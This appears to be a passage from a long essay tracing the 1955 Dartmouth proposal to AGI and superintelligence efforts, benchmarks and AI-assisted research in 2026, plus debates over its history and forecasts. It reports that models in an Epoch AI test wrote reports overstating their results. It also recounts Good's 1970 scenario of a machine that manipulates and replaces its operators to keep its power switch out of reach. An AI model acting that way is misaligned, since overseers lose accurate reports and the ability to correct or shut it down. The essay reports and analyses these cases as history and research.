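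The Information reported that the companies agreed in 2023 to define AGI as systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to OpenAI's earliest investors, about $100 billion. This definition is easier to apply than the charter's, but it measures profit rather than what a system can do. A company might make $100 billion from a system that can do little besides write advertisements, while a system that could do nearly every job might never earn that much if competitors sold equally good ones at cost.

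In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had built AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also extended its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, so it would lose less than before if OpenAI made such a declaration.

The clause seems to have ended on 27 April 2026, before any panel had to decide whether a system was AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced that day that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence through 2032. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison infers that the clause no longer applies, which is the natural reading.

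### Superintelligence as a product, and a call to prohibit it

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and the next month co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. Meta and Microsoft announced superintelligence teams in 2025. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set out Meta's goal in an open letter that July, and Suleyman, who had moved from DeepMind to Microsoft, set out Microsoft's in an essay in November.

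| Company | Target | Route | Date | Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Superintelligence | A safe superintelligence, and no other product first | Unspecified scientific and engineering breakthroughs | None | Safety research must stay ahead of the system's abilities |
| Meta | A "personal superintelligence" for everyone | Large-scale computing, with AI systems that have begun to improve themselves | "Now in sight" | Each person directs their own, and Meta takes care over which models it releases openly |
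| Microsoft | A "humanist superintelligence" that serves people | Systems for particular problems, such as medical diagnosis | Two to three years for medicine | Limits on how independently the systems can act |

The three companies use "superintelligence" to mean different things. Bostrom's definition excludes a system that is superhuman only at diagnosis, just as it excludes the chess computer Deep Blue. Meta's version sounds more like a very capable assistant. Only Safe Superintelligence clearly proposes to build what Good called an ultraintelligent machine, and it has said less than the other two about how it would do so.

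On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. They did not call for a ban on AGI or on AI in general. They included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

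A ban of this kind would need a boundary, and Genewein and colleagues show why that would be hard to draw. They imagine millions or billions of copies of an AGI, each no more intelligent than a person but running much faster. They find it hard to argue that this would not be superintelligence. If so, a company could cross the boundary by buying more computers, without developing a new model. Regulators would have to limit how developers run a system as well as what they train.

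### Four ways past the human level

"From AGI to ASI", the paper by Genewein and colleagues, is the fullest account anyone at a leading company has given of how to get from human-level AI to artificial superintelligence (ASI). It describes four paths, which could combine:

- **Scaling.** Developers keep increasing computing power, model size and data.
- **New methods.** Someone replaces today's way of building AI with a better one.
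- **Groups of agents.** Many AGIs divide up the work, as the staff of a company do, and achieve together what none could alone.
- **Recursive improvement.** AI systems speed up AI research, which produces better systems, which speed it up further.

The fourth is close to Good's intelligence explosion. Good was certain of that outcome, but Genewein and colleagues think such improvement could explode, fade out quickly or do something in between. They note that there is no historical example on which to base a forecast.

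Scaling is easier to put numbers on. Hardware has been getting about 1.5 times better each year for the same money. Spending on it has grown about 2.5 times a year, and better algorithms have cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25

Genewein and colleagues round this down to tenfold growth a year. At that rate, useful computing power would grow ten billion times over in ten years. For every copy that can run today, ten billion could run then, which is more than the world's population.

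Spending can't keep growing 2.5-fold a year for ten years, because it would multiply by about 9,500. Starting from $100 billion a year, less than companies already spend, it would reach about $950 trillion a year, roughly eight times the current world economy. Genewein and colleagues allow for slower spending and calculate what the other two trends would do alone. They estimate that the cost of a fixed piece of AI work would still fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $244,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. Much intellectual work would become very cheap even if AI never became more capable than it is today.

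They also write that there is fairly broad agreement that current methods are not enough for AGI. Models' connections are fixed once training ends, so they don't keep learning as people do, and they still struggle to make robust decisions in interactive environments. This is hard to reconcile with Altman's confidence in January 2025 that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, unless he was counting methods still in development.

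Company leaders also expect AGI sooner than AI researchers as a whole do. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders expect it within one to four years, while the median date in the large survey of researchers was 2047. The leaders see unreleased models, so they may know more. But they also have to raise money, and Hassabis suspects that this affects what some of his competitors say.

### Using language

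The four aims of 1955 give a way to judge progress without relying on forecasts or a definition of AGI. The first was to find out how to make machines use language. People now ask AI models to translate, summarise, explain, draft letters and write programs, and most give their instructions in ordinary sentences. ChatGPT already had more than 300 million weekly users when Altman wrote *Reflections*.

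This aim has been met on any reasonable reading. The proposal did not require perfect language, and people also lose the thread of a long conversation. But the systems' remaining faults differ from a person's. Hassabis calls current systems "jagged" because they can answer a difficult question and then fail a fairly elementary one when its wording changes slightly. A person who could discuss quantum theory would rarely make that mistake.

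Turing had worried that learning a language depended too much on the senses and movement. Hassabis's explanation is that language models managed without these because language holds more information about the world than linguists had thought. He adds that people who rate a model's answers pass on a little of their own experience. This is a guess, but it would explain how a system that has never seen a door can say sensible things about opening one.

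### Forming abstractions

In 2010 Hassabis said there was no good machine-learning method for getting from what a system perceives to abstract knowledge, such as what a city is. Language models can explain what a city is, but they might be repeating explanations people have written. A better test of abstract knowledge would use situations nobody has written about.

*ARC-AGI-3*, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, is an attempt at one. It consists of simple games on a grid of coloured squares, without instructions, so the player has to work out the controls, the rules and the goal by playing. A game might contain a red square that moves when the player presses a key, and a wall that opens only after the red square has touched a blue square. A player who works this out on the first level can use the same idea on the next, where the colours and positions are different. The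 score depends on how many actions a system takes compared with people, so a system that tries everything at random scores very low.

In March people could solve all the games, while the leading models scored under 1 per cent. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent in a run that ARC Prize verified, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). That run used a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, and Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard one.

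The set-up is the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. It can affect, for example, how much of the earlier play the model can consult. The higher score better measures what a well-equipped system can do, and the lower one is fairer for comparing models. By either score, the improvement over eight months was very large.

The test is also very close to what Minsky wanted in 1955, which was a machine that forms abstractions of what it senses and does, and tries out plans internally before it acts. A high score is good evidence that the second aim has largely been met, though the games are much simpler than a kitchen or an office. The proposal also called for classifying the kinds of abstraction and describing how a machine could form each of them. Success at the games does not provide such a description, because nobody wrote the abstractions into the model.

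### A problem reserved for humans

The third aim was to make machines solve kinds of problems that only people could solve in 1955. Mathematics has the clearest cases, because a computer can check a proof line by line. On 23 November 2026, first Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a problem mathematicians had been trying to settle since the late 1970s. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

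The theorem concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into one number. For a table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, they are:

- the determinant, *ad* − *bc*
- the permanent, *ad* + *bc*

For larger tables, the determinant and the permanent both combine all the products that take one number from each row and each column. The permanent adds all these products, while the determinant adds half and subtracts the other half. If each row is a worker, each column is a job, and a 1 means the worker can do the job, the permanent counts the ways to give every worker a different job.

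The determinant looks more complicated than the permanent but is much easier to calculate. Subtracting one row from another does not change the determinant, so one can use such subtractions to turn most of the table into zeros. These subtractions do change the permanent. For example, a two-by-two table of 1s has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 2. Subtracting the top row from the bottom one turns the bottom row into zeros, which leaves the determinant at 0 but changes the permanent to 0, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer for the permanent.

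| Rows and columns | Products to combine | Steps for the determinant, roughly | Steps for the permanent by a good known method, roughly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 120 | 40 | 160 |
| 10 | 3.6 million | 330 | 10,000 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10^18 | 2,700 | 21 million |
| 50 | 3 × 10^64 | 42,000 | 5.6 × 10^16 |

The steps for the determinant grow roughly with the cube of the table's size. The known method for the permanent avoids listing every product, but its steps still more than double with each extra row. The new proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications, including any not yet discovered, can keep the number of steps for the permanent below a fixed power of the table's size, whether the cube or the hundredth power, for tables of every size.

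In *VP ≠ VNP* (November 2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called this the most important result of the year in his field "for now". Complexity theory descends in part from questions like the proposal's fourth problem, how to measure the efficiency of a calculation, and a machine has now proved a major theorem on that subject.

The set of problems "now reserved for humans" shrinks as machines improve, so AI research can meet the aim many times without completing it. Hassabis said in January 2026 that solving other people's problems is much easier than proposing an important new conjecture, and that AI systems were nowhere near doing the latter. The VP ≠ VNP proofs are consistent with this, since people had posed the problem, but they show that machines can solve problems that the best human specialists had worked on for decades without success.

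### Improving themselves

The fourth aim was to make machines improve themselves. A model in ordinary use hardly does this, because its connections don't change as it has conversations. It can keep notes, but Tom's Guide lists continuous learning first among the problems Hassabis thought researchers still had to solve. AI systems have made more progress in helping to build their successors, and three measurements from the autumn of 2026 suggest how much.

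Anthropic estimated in September that its model Claude had led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings used in the estimate, so the percentage depends on how they rated who led each piece of work. The increase is more informative than the August figure if the models used the same standard for both months.

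In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI used a narrower measure, the share of research tasks handed to AI agents that the agents completed without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it estimated this share at 46 per cent in October, up from 23 per cent in March. The share was 79 per cent for all tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI's researchers chose which tasks to hand over, and they may have kept back the ones they expected an agent to fail.

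How much time this saves depends on how long the results take to check. Suppose researchers give agents 100 tasks that would each take a person three hours. The agents complete 46, which saves 138 hours. If each of the 100 results takes half an hour to check, checking takes 50 hours and the researchers still save 88. If each takes an hour and a half, checking takes 150 hours, and the researchers would have spent less time doing all the work themselves.

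OpenAI had also reported that its agents did 3.1 workdays of work for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

The research group Epoch AI tested whether models could produce an original research idea. For *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it asked them to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had no information about. After experiments that cost thousands of dollars, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both wrote reports that overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully succeeding, but they already had information about the human method, so their results are hard to compare.

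The three measurements are compatible. Agents now do a large share of the many research tasks that somebody can specify exactly, whereas Epoch's test gave the models a goal and left them to find the idea. The test covered only one problem, and stronger models have appeared since, so it does not show that AI systems can't have such ideas. But it is the only one of the three measurements that an outside group carried out, and it comes closest to measuring what Good's argument requires.

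Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider forecasts of slow progress if AI systems substantially automate more than half of AI research. OpenAI's figure of 46 per cent is close to that threshold, but it measures success on selected tasks that take a few hours. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent measures something closer to what Sarma and colleagues describe, and is about half the threshold. The fourth aim has therefore been partly met, since AI systems do real work on their successors but people still set the direction.

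### Old methods and new ones

The 1955 proposal did describe some of the methods that led to these results, though its authors did not always pursue them.

| Aim | What the 1955 authors suggested | What worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Language | A new formal language, with rules of reasoning and conjecture | Training networks to predict human text |
| Abstractions | Working out the kinds of abstraction; arranging model neurons to form concepts | Networks that form their own concepts in training |
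| Human problems | Programs with good methods of search, perhaps with some guided randomness | Trained models that write out many steps of reasoning and try different approaches |
| Self-improvement | Unspecified schemes that deserved further study | Models that write code and run experiments for the next model |

Progress on language owes the least to the 1955 proposal. McCarthy's proposed artificial language played no part in it, and the nearest precursor to today's language models is Ray Solomonoff's 1956 paper on learning to predict sequences of symbols. But the proposal also supposed that much of human thought consists of manipulating words. Models now solve hard problems better when they first write out their reasoning in words, which gives the idea some support, at least as a way to build a machine.

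Progress on abstraction owes more to the 1955 proposal, whose third problem was how a net of hypothetical neurons could form concepts. Minsky and Rochester later turned away from such nets. Minsky had also expected that learning from success and failure alone would be painfully slow, and he was right about learning that starts from nothing. Today's models first learn from a huge amount of human text and only then practise on tasks with rewards. According to Genewein and colleagues, this second stage has begun to take at least as much computing as the first.

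The mathematical proofs combine old and new methods. The search for useful intermediate steps resembles Newell and Simon's work, and there is an element of chance, as Rochester proposed, because a language model usually picks each next word partly at random. However, the model learns which steps are worth trying through training, whereas the Logic Theorist used rules that its programmers wrote. The programs that check the finished proof mechanically continue Wang's approach.

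## How the link between 1955 and today is interpreted

AI systems now do much of what McCarthy and his colleagues hoped for in 1955, mostly by methods they did not pursue. Writers disagree about whether this means that today's work on general intelligence continues the 1955 project. They disagree partly about facts, such as who wanted a general machine and when, and partly about which people and documents count as the start of the field.

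### An old goal or a later one

Müller and Bostrom see AGI research as resuming the project of the Dartmouth conjecture after a long interruption. They describe participants in the 2012 AGI conference as committed to the view that research should now "return" to general intelligence, which assumes that the field started there.

This reading would be wrong if the founders had wanted only a set of separate programs. McCarthy's draft lecture of 1971 and Ray Solomonoff's notes from the summer of 1956 suggest that at least some of them wanted more. But the people who revived the goal also brought in ideas of their own, such as whole brain emulation, which the founders had not proposed. When Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level machines, 46 per cent of the respondents from the AGI conference included whole brain emulation in their answers, compared with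 none of the 29 respondents from a list of the field's most cited authors.

Correa da Silva (2025), in *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, takes nearly the opposite view. He reads the 1955 proposal as a scientific programme to model observable features of intelligence and test the models against people and animals. On this reading, a machine that surpassed human intelligence would be a failed experiment, just as a weather model that produced better weather than the real atmosphere would be a bad model. He concludes that the programme "precludes" both general intelligence and superintelligence.

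That reasoning fits Newell and Simon, who wanted their programs to go through the same steps as a person, but not the proposal, which never requires anyone to check a machine against a brain. Correa da Silva added that requirement, and his conclusion depends on it. A machine that solved "problems now reserved for humans" better than any human would have met the third aim, and Shannon's plan to compute reliably with unreliable parts could succeed however brains work.

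A weaker interpretation, which is harder to dismiss, is that the proposal listed separate problems and the idea of a general or superhuman machine came from other writers, such as Turing and Good. This is a fair description of the text, but it is less convincing as a description of the founders because there is some evidence that they had already encountered the larger idea.

*AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012) quotes a 1948 paper in which von Neumann argued that simple automata can build only automata simpler than themselves, but that automata above a certain level of complexity could reproduce, "or even construct higher entities". He gave the paper at the Hixon Symposium, and McCarthy traced his interest in AI to that meeting. In lectures the next year, von Neumann said that the process could become "explosive", with each automaton producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities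 than itself". He was talking about complexity rather than intelligence, and he gave no reason to expect such machines soon. Still, McCarthy probably came across the idea of machines that build better machines seven years before he wrote the 1955 proposal.

### The name, the grant and the older work

Some historians doubt that the summer of 1956 deserves so much attention. *An introduction to the history of AI* aims to move past the "conventional origin myths" that AI was invented at Dartmouth in 1956 or by Turing in 1950. Kline used unpublished archives to study how the Dartmouth workshop came about and how AI was related to cybernetics and automata studies. In *Animo nullius*, Penn (2023) argues that the workshop did not establish the field, citing Kline's findings that its grant was halved and its attendance was patchy.

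The Rockefeller Foundation's officers had expected little from McCarthy's project. Warren Weaver, its director of natural sciences, told Robert Morison privately that he was "very doubtful" that the foundation ought to do anything about McCarthy's request. Morison wanted psychologists to attend, if only to stop the group from "speculating too wildly on how the brain might work", but none did.

Penn thinks that steady support from companies and the military made AI a discipline. McCarthy had never tried to program a computer before 1955, and neither Dartmouth nor Stanford, which he had just left, owned a stored-program machine. Rochester invited him to spend that summer at IBM, and IBM then paid for a computing centre at MIT that served colleges across New England, with McCarthy as Dartmouth's representative. In 1958 he and Minsky started the MIT Artificial Intelligence Project with two programmers,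 a secretary, a typewriting machine and six graduate students. Within a few years its annual budget was reportedly in the millions. Between 1970 and 1980, MIT, Stanford and the Stanford Research Institute received more than 70 per cent of the AI funding from the Defense Department's research agency.

Cybernetics had conferences and famous members but no comparable base. Penn cites the historian Andrew Pickering, who argues that cybernetics had trouble reproducing itself because it had no way to train students or grant degrees. Money alone can't explain the difference, because Weaver and Morison had also funded the research by Wiener and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth that led to Wiener's *Cybernetics*. Laboratories and doctoral students probably mattered more than any single grant.

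The name also helped. In his Communications of the ACM column, Haigh calls AI a brand that researchers at a few elite institutions used to tie their work to lofty goals and win support. The brand took in existing research on automata and neural networks, but in the 1960s AI's leaders drew firmer boundaries and excluded some of that earlier work. The effect is visible in citations. Researchers cited work on neural networks more than symbolic work through the 1950s and into the early 1960s, but far less in the 1970s and 1980s. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon, who between them founded the three leading American centres for AI, were four of the first eleven winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. Penn traces the phrase "founding fathers" to Pamela McCorduck's 1979 popular history.

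On balance, the historians are right that the name "artificial intelligence" and the money mattered more than the summer's research. The research had some influence, since the geometry program and Lisp both drew on the workshop. But Newell and Simon arrived with their program already written and went on for years without using the name.

The lofty goals were not necessarily only for show, since McCarthy also expressed such ambitions in private, when he wasn't writing for a funder. In undated notes that Penn quotes, he wrote that the AI problem would "settle the main problems of epistemology in a scientific way".

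Penn also argues that AI's theory owes more to capitalism than to the study of the brain. His thesis, *Inventing Intelligence* (2020), connects Simon's work to management science, McCarthy's to automatic coding, Minsky's to cybernetics and Rosenblatt's to the economics of Friedrich Hayek. The case for Simon is good, because the Logic Theorist reused ideas from *Administrative Behavior*, his 1947 book on how organizations make decisions. This is one more reason to doubt that the founders were trying to copy brains. The case for Rosenblatt is weaker, because he cited Hayek's book on how networks of nerve cells might sort sensations into kinds, rather than Hayek's economics.

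### Transhumanism and eugenics

Other critics focus less on 1955 than on why AGI became a goal again. The DAIR Institute, a research organisation founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, opens its page about the 2024 paper *The TESCREAL Bundle* with that question. In the paper, Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century.

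"TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Eugenicists wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children, while transhumanists want to do so with technology. Some transhumanists hope that intelligent machines will succeed people or merge with them. Gebru and Torres think that racism, ableism and other attitudes of the eugenicists remain widespread among people building AGI, and that talk of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" helps those people avoid accountability. Gebru and Torres recommend building systems for defined tasks, for which engineers can develop safety procedures.

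The AGI revival is linked to transhumanism. According to Muehlhauser's timeline, many ideas that Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Goertzel later developed in public first appeared on the extropians' mailing list, launched in 1991. Goertzel edited the book that gave AGI its name. There is also some support for a link between transhumanism and eugenics. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society. I. J. Good also wrote about specially bred geniuses in 1962.

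But general AI as a goal is older than organised transhumanism, which Globaia's summary of the paper dates to the late 1980s. Simon predicted in 1957 that machines would handle the whole range of problems people work on, and McCarthy called for general AI in 1971. Gebru and Torres can therefore explain at most why the goal came back and who paid for it.

The claim about present attitudes needs evidence about people today, which intellectual history alone can't provide. Researchers can adopt a movement's goal without its prejudices, or acquire the same prejudices elsewhere. According to Globaia's summary, many people working on AI don't know how close they are to these ideologies, and the paper's claim is about the ideologies driving the AI race. That focus makes the claim fairer but harder to test.

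Brennan, in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, grants that the label helps outsiders see what these views have in common. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will lead to deaths, yet both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will shape the long-term future. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the seven views as holding them all. Many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without being transhumanists. Brennan also thinks the real dispute is about facts, because someone who expects AI to threaten human survival within thirty years will give it priority whatever their philosophy.

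### AGI as a north star

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to the goal itself and leave its ancestry alone. They describe six traps that they think talk of AGI makes worse:

- **Illusion of consensus.** People use the term as if they agreed on what it means.
- **Supercharging bad science.** Experiments can't refute a claim about something nobody has defined.
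- **Presuming value-neutrality.** Definitions present political or ethical choices as technical ones.
- **Goal lottery.** Luck or money decides which goal wins, as when OpenAI's charter measures intelligence by economic value.
- **Generality debt.** Developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.
- **Normalized exclusion.** A few companies with enormous computers set the direction for everyone else.

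Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals, chosen by a wider range of people. Another option is to define AGI better instead of dropping it, as Morris and colleagues tried to do with their levels. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues admit that they can't rule this out, but they think the word has become too charged for careful definitions to help, and that a single goal leaves too little room for others. If the field must have one overall aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. That aim is even less specific than AGI, so it fits poorly with their call for specific goals.

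"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" cites the 1955 Dartmouth proposal as an early case of interest in human-level intelligence as a north star. The proposal is a better example of what the paper recommends, which is specific goals and a variety of approaches, because it divided the subject into seven problems and each author brought his own plan.

The history of language models contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI and DeepMind aimed for general intelligence from the start and built some of the most capable systems, which suggests that a vague goal can be productive. But the transformer, on which these systems depend, came from Google researchers who were working on machine translation, a highly specific goal.

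Belsunces Gonçalves explains how a vague goal can survive disappointment. The promoters of a technology with broad promises can change the promise, whereas a narrowly defined product such as insulin either works or fails. Investors with different hopes can also all back the same company. He calls AGI "deep hype" and traces it to venture capitalists and longtermists in this century. This history of the idea starts too late, for the same reason as the transhumanist account. His description of how companies raise money is plausible, but investors have reasons to exaggerate whether or not a technology works. Hype alone would explain AGI's popularity only if the systems had failed to improve, and they have improved a great deal.

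### Did the pioneers ignore the danger?

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the pioneers of AI mostly did not consider machines more intelligent than humans, and gave no serious thought to safety. Turing had told an audience in 1951 to expect machines to take control. Norbert Wiener discussed in more detail what could go wrong.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960, Wiener argued that machines can surpass their makers' abilities, and cited Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had beaten Samuel himself. He added that a machine that learns may develop strategies its programmer doesn't understand, and may act too fast for anyone to step in. If people can't interfere once the machine has started, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a machine trained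 on war games that pursued victory, as the rules of the game defined it, at the cost of the country it was meant to defend. The machine could do this without malice or a wish for power, simply because someone had given it the wrong goal.

Samuel, who had attended the Dartmouth workshop, published a refutation in the same journal that year. He argued that a machine has no will of its own and produces only what people have put into it. This misses much of Wiener's point, since people did put in the goal in the war-game example. But it shows that a participant in the 1956 workshop had considered the danger and dismissed it.

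Good returned to the subject in 1970, in a passage that Muehlhauser's timeline reprints. Some people had suggested keeping a hand on an ultraintelligent machine's power switch. Good replied that the machine could recommend its own operators, advise paying them well, and choose older men who weren't worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed. He concluded that people must watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. Good's account adds a step missing from Turing's talk, in which the machine gains control through advice that people choose to follow. Good hoped that researchers would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

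In a 1972 poll, Donald Michie also asked researchers about the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs. Müller and Bostrom report that about half of those who answered called the risk negligible, and most of the rest called it substantial.

Whether Bostrom is right therefore depends on who counts as a pioneer and what counts as serious thought. Of the four Dartmouth proposers, Shannon had mentioned a machine takeover as a distant problem and Minsky had written about machines surpassing people, but neither worked on how to control such machines. If "pioneers" means these four and the other leaders of the early AI laboratories, Bostrom's claim is right about safety but somewhat too strong about superhuman machines. If it also includes Turing, Wiener and Good, the claim is wrong about three of the most important early writers on the subject. Wiener is often left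 out because AI's leaders defined their field to exclude cybernetics. This makes the field's early record on safety look worse than that of the wider group of people who were thinking about intelligent machines.

Bostrom's claim is best supported for research, since hardly anyone did sustained work on controlling such machines before the 2000s. But "dismissed" or "postponed" would describe most of the early field better than "ignored".

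### Wrong before, so wrong now

Many people draw a simple lesson from the forecasts of the 1950s and 1960s. Set out in full, the argument goes like this:

1. AI researchers have repeatedly predicted human-level machines within a few decades.
2. Each time, the date passed without such machines.
3. Today's forecasters have no better evidence than their predecessors had.
4. Today's forecasts are therefore probably too early as well.

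The history supports the claim that researchers have repeatedly been wrong in predicting general AI soon less than people suppose. Muehlhauser found one period, from 1956 to about 1973, in which leading researchers expected it soon, and he thinks later writers exaggerate even that. The boom of the 1980s was about expert systems. So the failed predictions come mainly from one generation of researchers, several of whom knew one another well.

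In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analyzed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction was made. The pattern was much the same for experts, non-experts, and predictions that had already failed. Such a date is close enough to interest people but far enough away that the predictor may never be held accountable if it is wrong. Müller and Bostrom cite this research for the view that predictions tend to put human-level AI about 25 years away, no matter when they are made.

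The sample may be part of the reason. Contractors for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gathered the predictions, and Muehlhauser later sorted 65 of them. Five came from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from interviews that one blogger conducted in 2011 and 2012. Those three groups account for about 70 per cent of the total, so the collection is much better evidence of what a few circles believed than of what AI researchers in general believed.

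A selection of better-known forecasts shows the same clustering until very recently.

| Year | Who expected it | What they expected | Wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | Simon | Machines technically able to do any human work | 20 years |
| 1970 | Good | An ultraintelligent machine | About 24 years |
| 2010 | Legg | AGI | 20 years |
| 2012–2013 | Müller and Bostrom's respondents (median, for an even chance) | Machines able to do most human professions | About 28 years |
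| 2023 | AI researchers in a large survey (median) | Machines better than people at every task | 24 years |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | AGI | Two to three years |

Hassabis runs an AI company, so his forecast in the last row isn't comparable with a survey. But neither his forecast nor Legg's, which Hassabis still considered roughly on track many years later, fits the rule that AGI is always 25 years away. A forecast is more informative if its date stays the same as it approaches than if the date moves later, as Good's did.

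Even if all four steps were sound, a poor record would show only that forecasters are unreliable, and unreliable forecasts can put an event too late as well as too early. Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries now looks far too long. Early forecasts would also have failed even if success were now close. If someone had predicted human-level AI "in 20 years" every year since 1956, most of those predictions would have failed by now, whether human-level AI was one year away or impossible.

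The record of failure by itself justifies a low starting estimate for the chance of AGI, but not one close to zero. Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next try after *n* straight failures at 1/(*n* + 2). Seven decades have passed since the Dartmouth workshop without AGI in the demanding sense, so the rule gives a rough estimate of 1/9, or about 11 per cent, for the next decade.

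New evidence then changes that estimate. Suppose that results like those of 2025 and 2026 are four times as likely if AGI is less than a decade away as if it is further off. The odds rise from 1:8 to 4:8, a probability of 33 per cent. If the results are ten times as likely, the probability is 56 per cent. These multipliers are guesses, but most of the disagreement is about their size, and the forecasts of 1960 are little help in resolving it.

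The results of the last two years are relevant mainly to the third step. Simon was extrapolating from a program that proved 38 textbook theorems and could do nothing else. Today's forecasters have much better evidence: general-purpose models that converse, write software, prove major theorems and work out the rules of unfamiliar games. They could still repeat his mistake in a milder form by assuming that the remaining abilities are of the same kind as those already achieved. Learning continuously from experience and coming up with original research ideas may be harder than they look. This argument is about AI itself and does not depend on the history of forecasts.

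### Dartmouth at fifty and at seventy

Dartmouth College has held two large anniversary meetings, and each presented 1956 in a way that suited its own time. The 2006 meeting brought surviving participants together with later researchers and a group of graduate students. Two in five voters there said that machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Only 21 per cent said that people would never understand the brain's basic mental steps well enough to simulate human thought, and 14 per cent said the same of the brain's overall organisation. Different numbers of people answered each question, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but many in the audience seem to have thought that machines could simulate human thought without simulating all of intelligence.

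Müller and Bostrom could take the vote as a sign of how far the field had moved from its founders' hopes. Correa da Silva sees more continuity in the meeting, since the field was still organized roughly around the proposal's seven problems. He also quotes Minsky's complaint there that too many researchers did what was popular and published only their successes.

Twenty years later, the college described the conference's question differently. Dartmouth News' *Celebrating an AI Milestone and Guiding the Future* (2026), which announced the anniversary programme in February, gives the question in one place as whether machines could think, and in another as how they could be made to solve human problems. The first is Turing's question and does not appear in the proposal, while the second is close to the proposal's third aim.

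Popular accounts often claim more for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop than historians would accept. An article from the University of Sydney (2024) compares it to a "mythical Big Bang" from which neural networks and deep learning came, although McCulloch and Pitts had published their model neurons thirteen years earlier. Dartmouth's *The Research Conference Where AI Began* calls it the birth of the field. The college's list of anniversary events, *Signature Events*, makes the narrower claim that AI "got its name" there.

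The main conference, *What Must Remain Human?*, took place from 29 to 31 October 2026. The Rockefeller Foundation, which had hesitated over a $7,500 grant in 1955, helped to pay for it. According to Dartmouth, the speakers, who included critics of AI, discussed where it should never replace human judgment, who is accountable when it fails and what it costs. This theme differed from the question the organisers had put to their audience in 2006, which was when, if ever, machines would match people.
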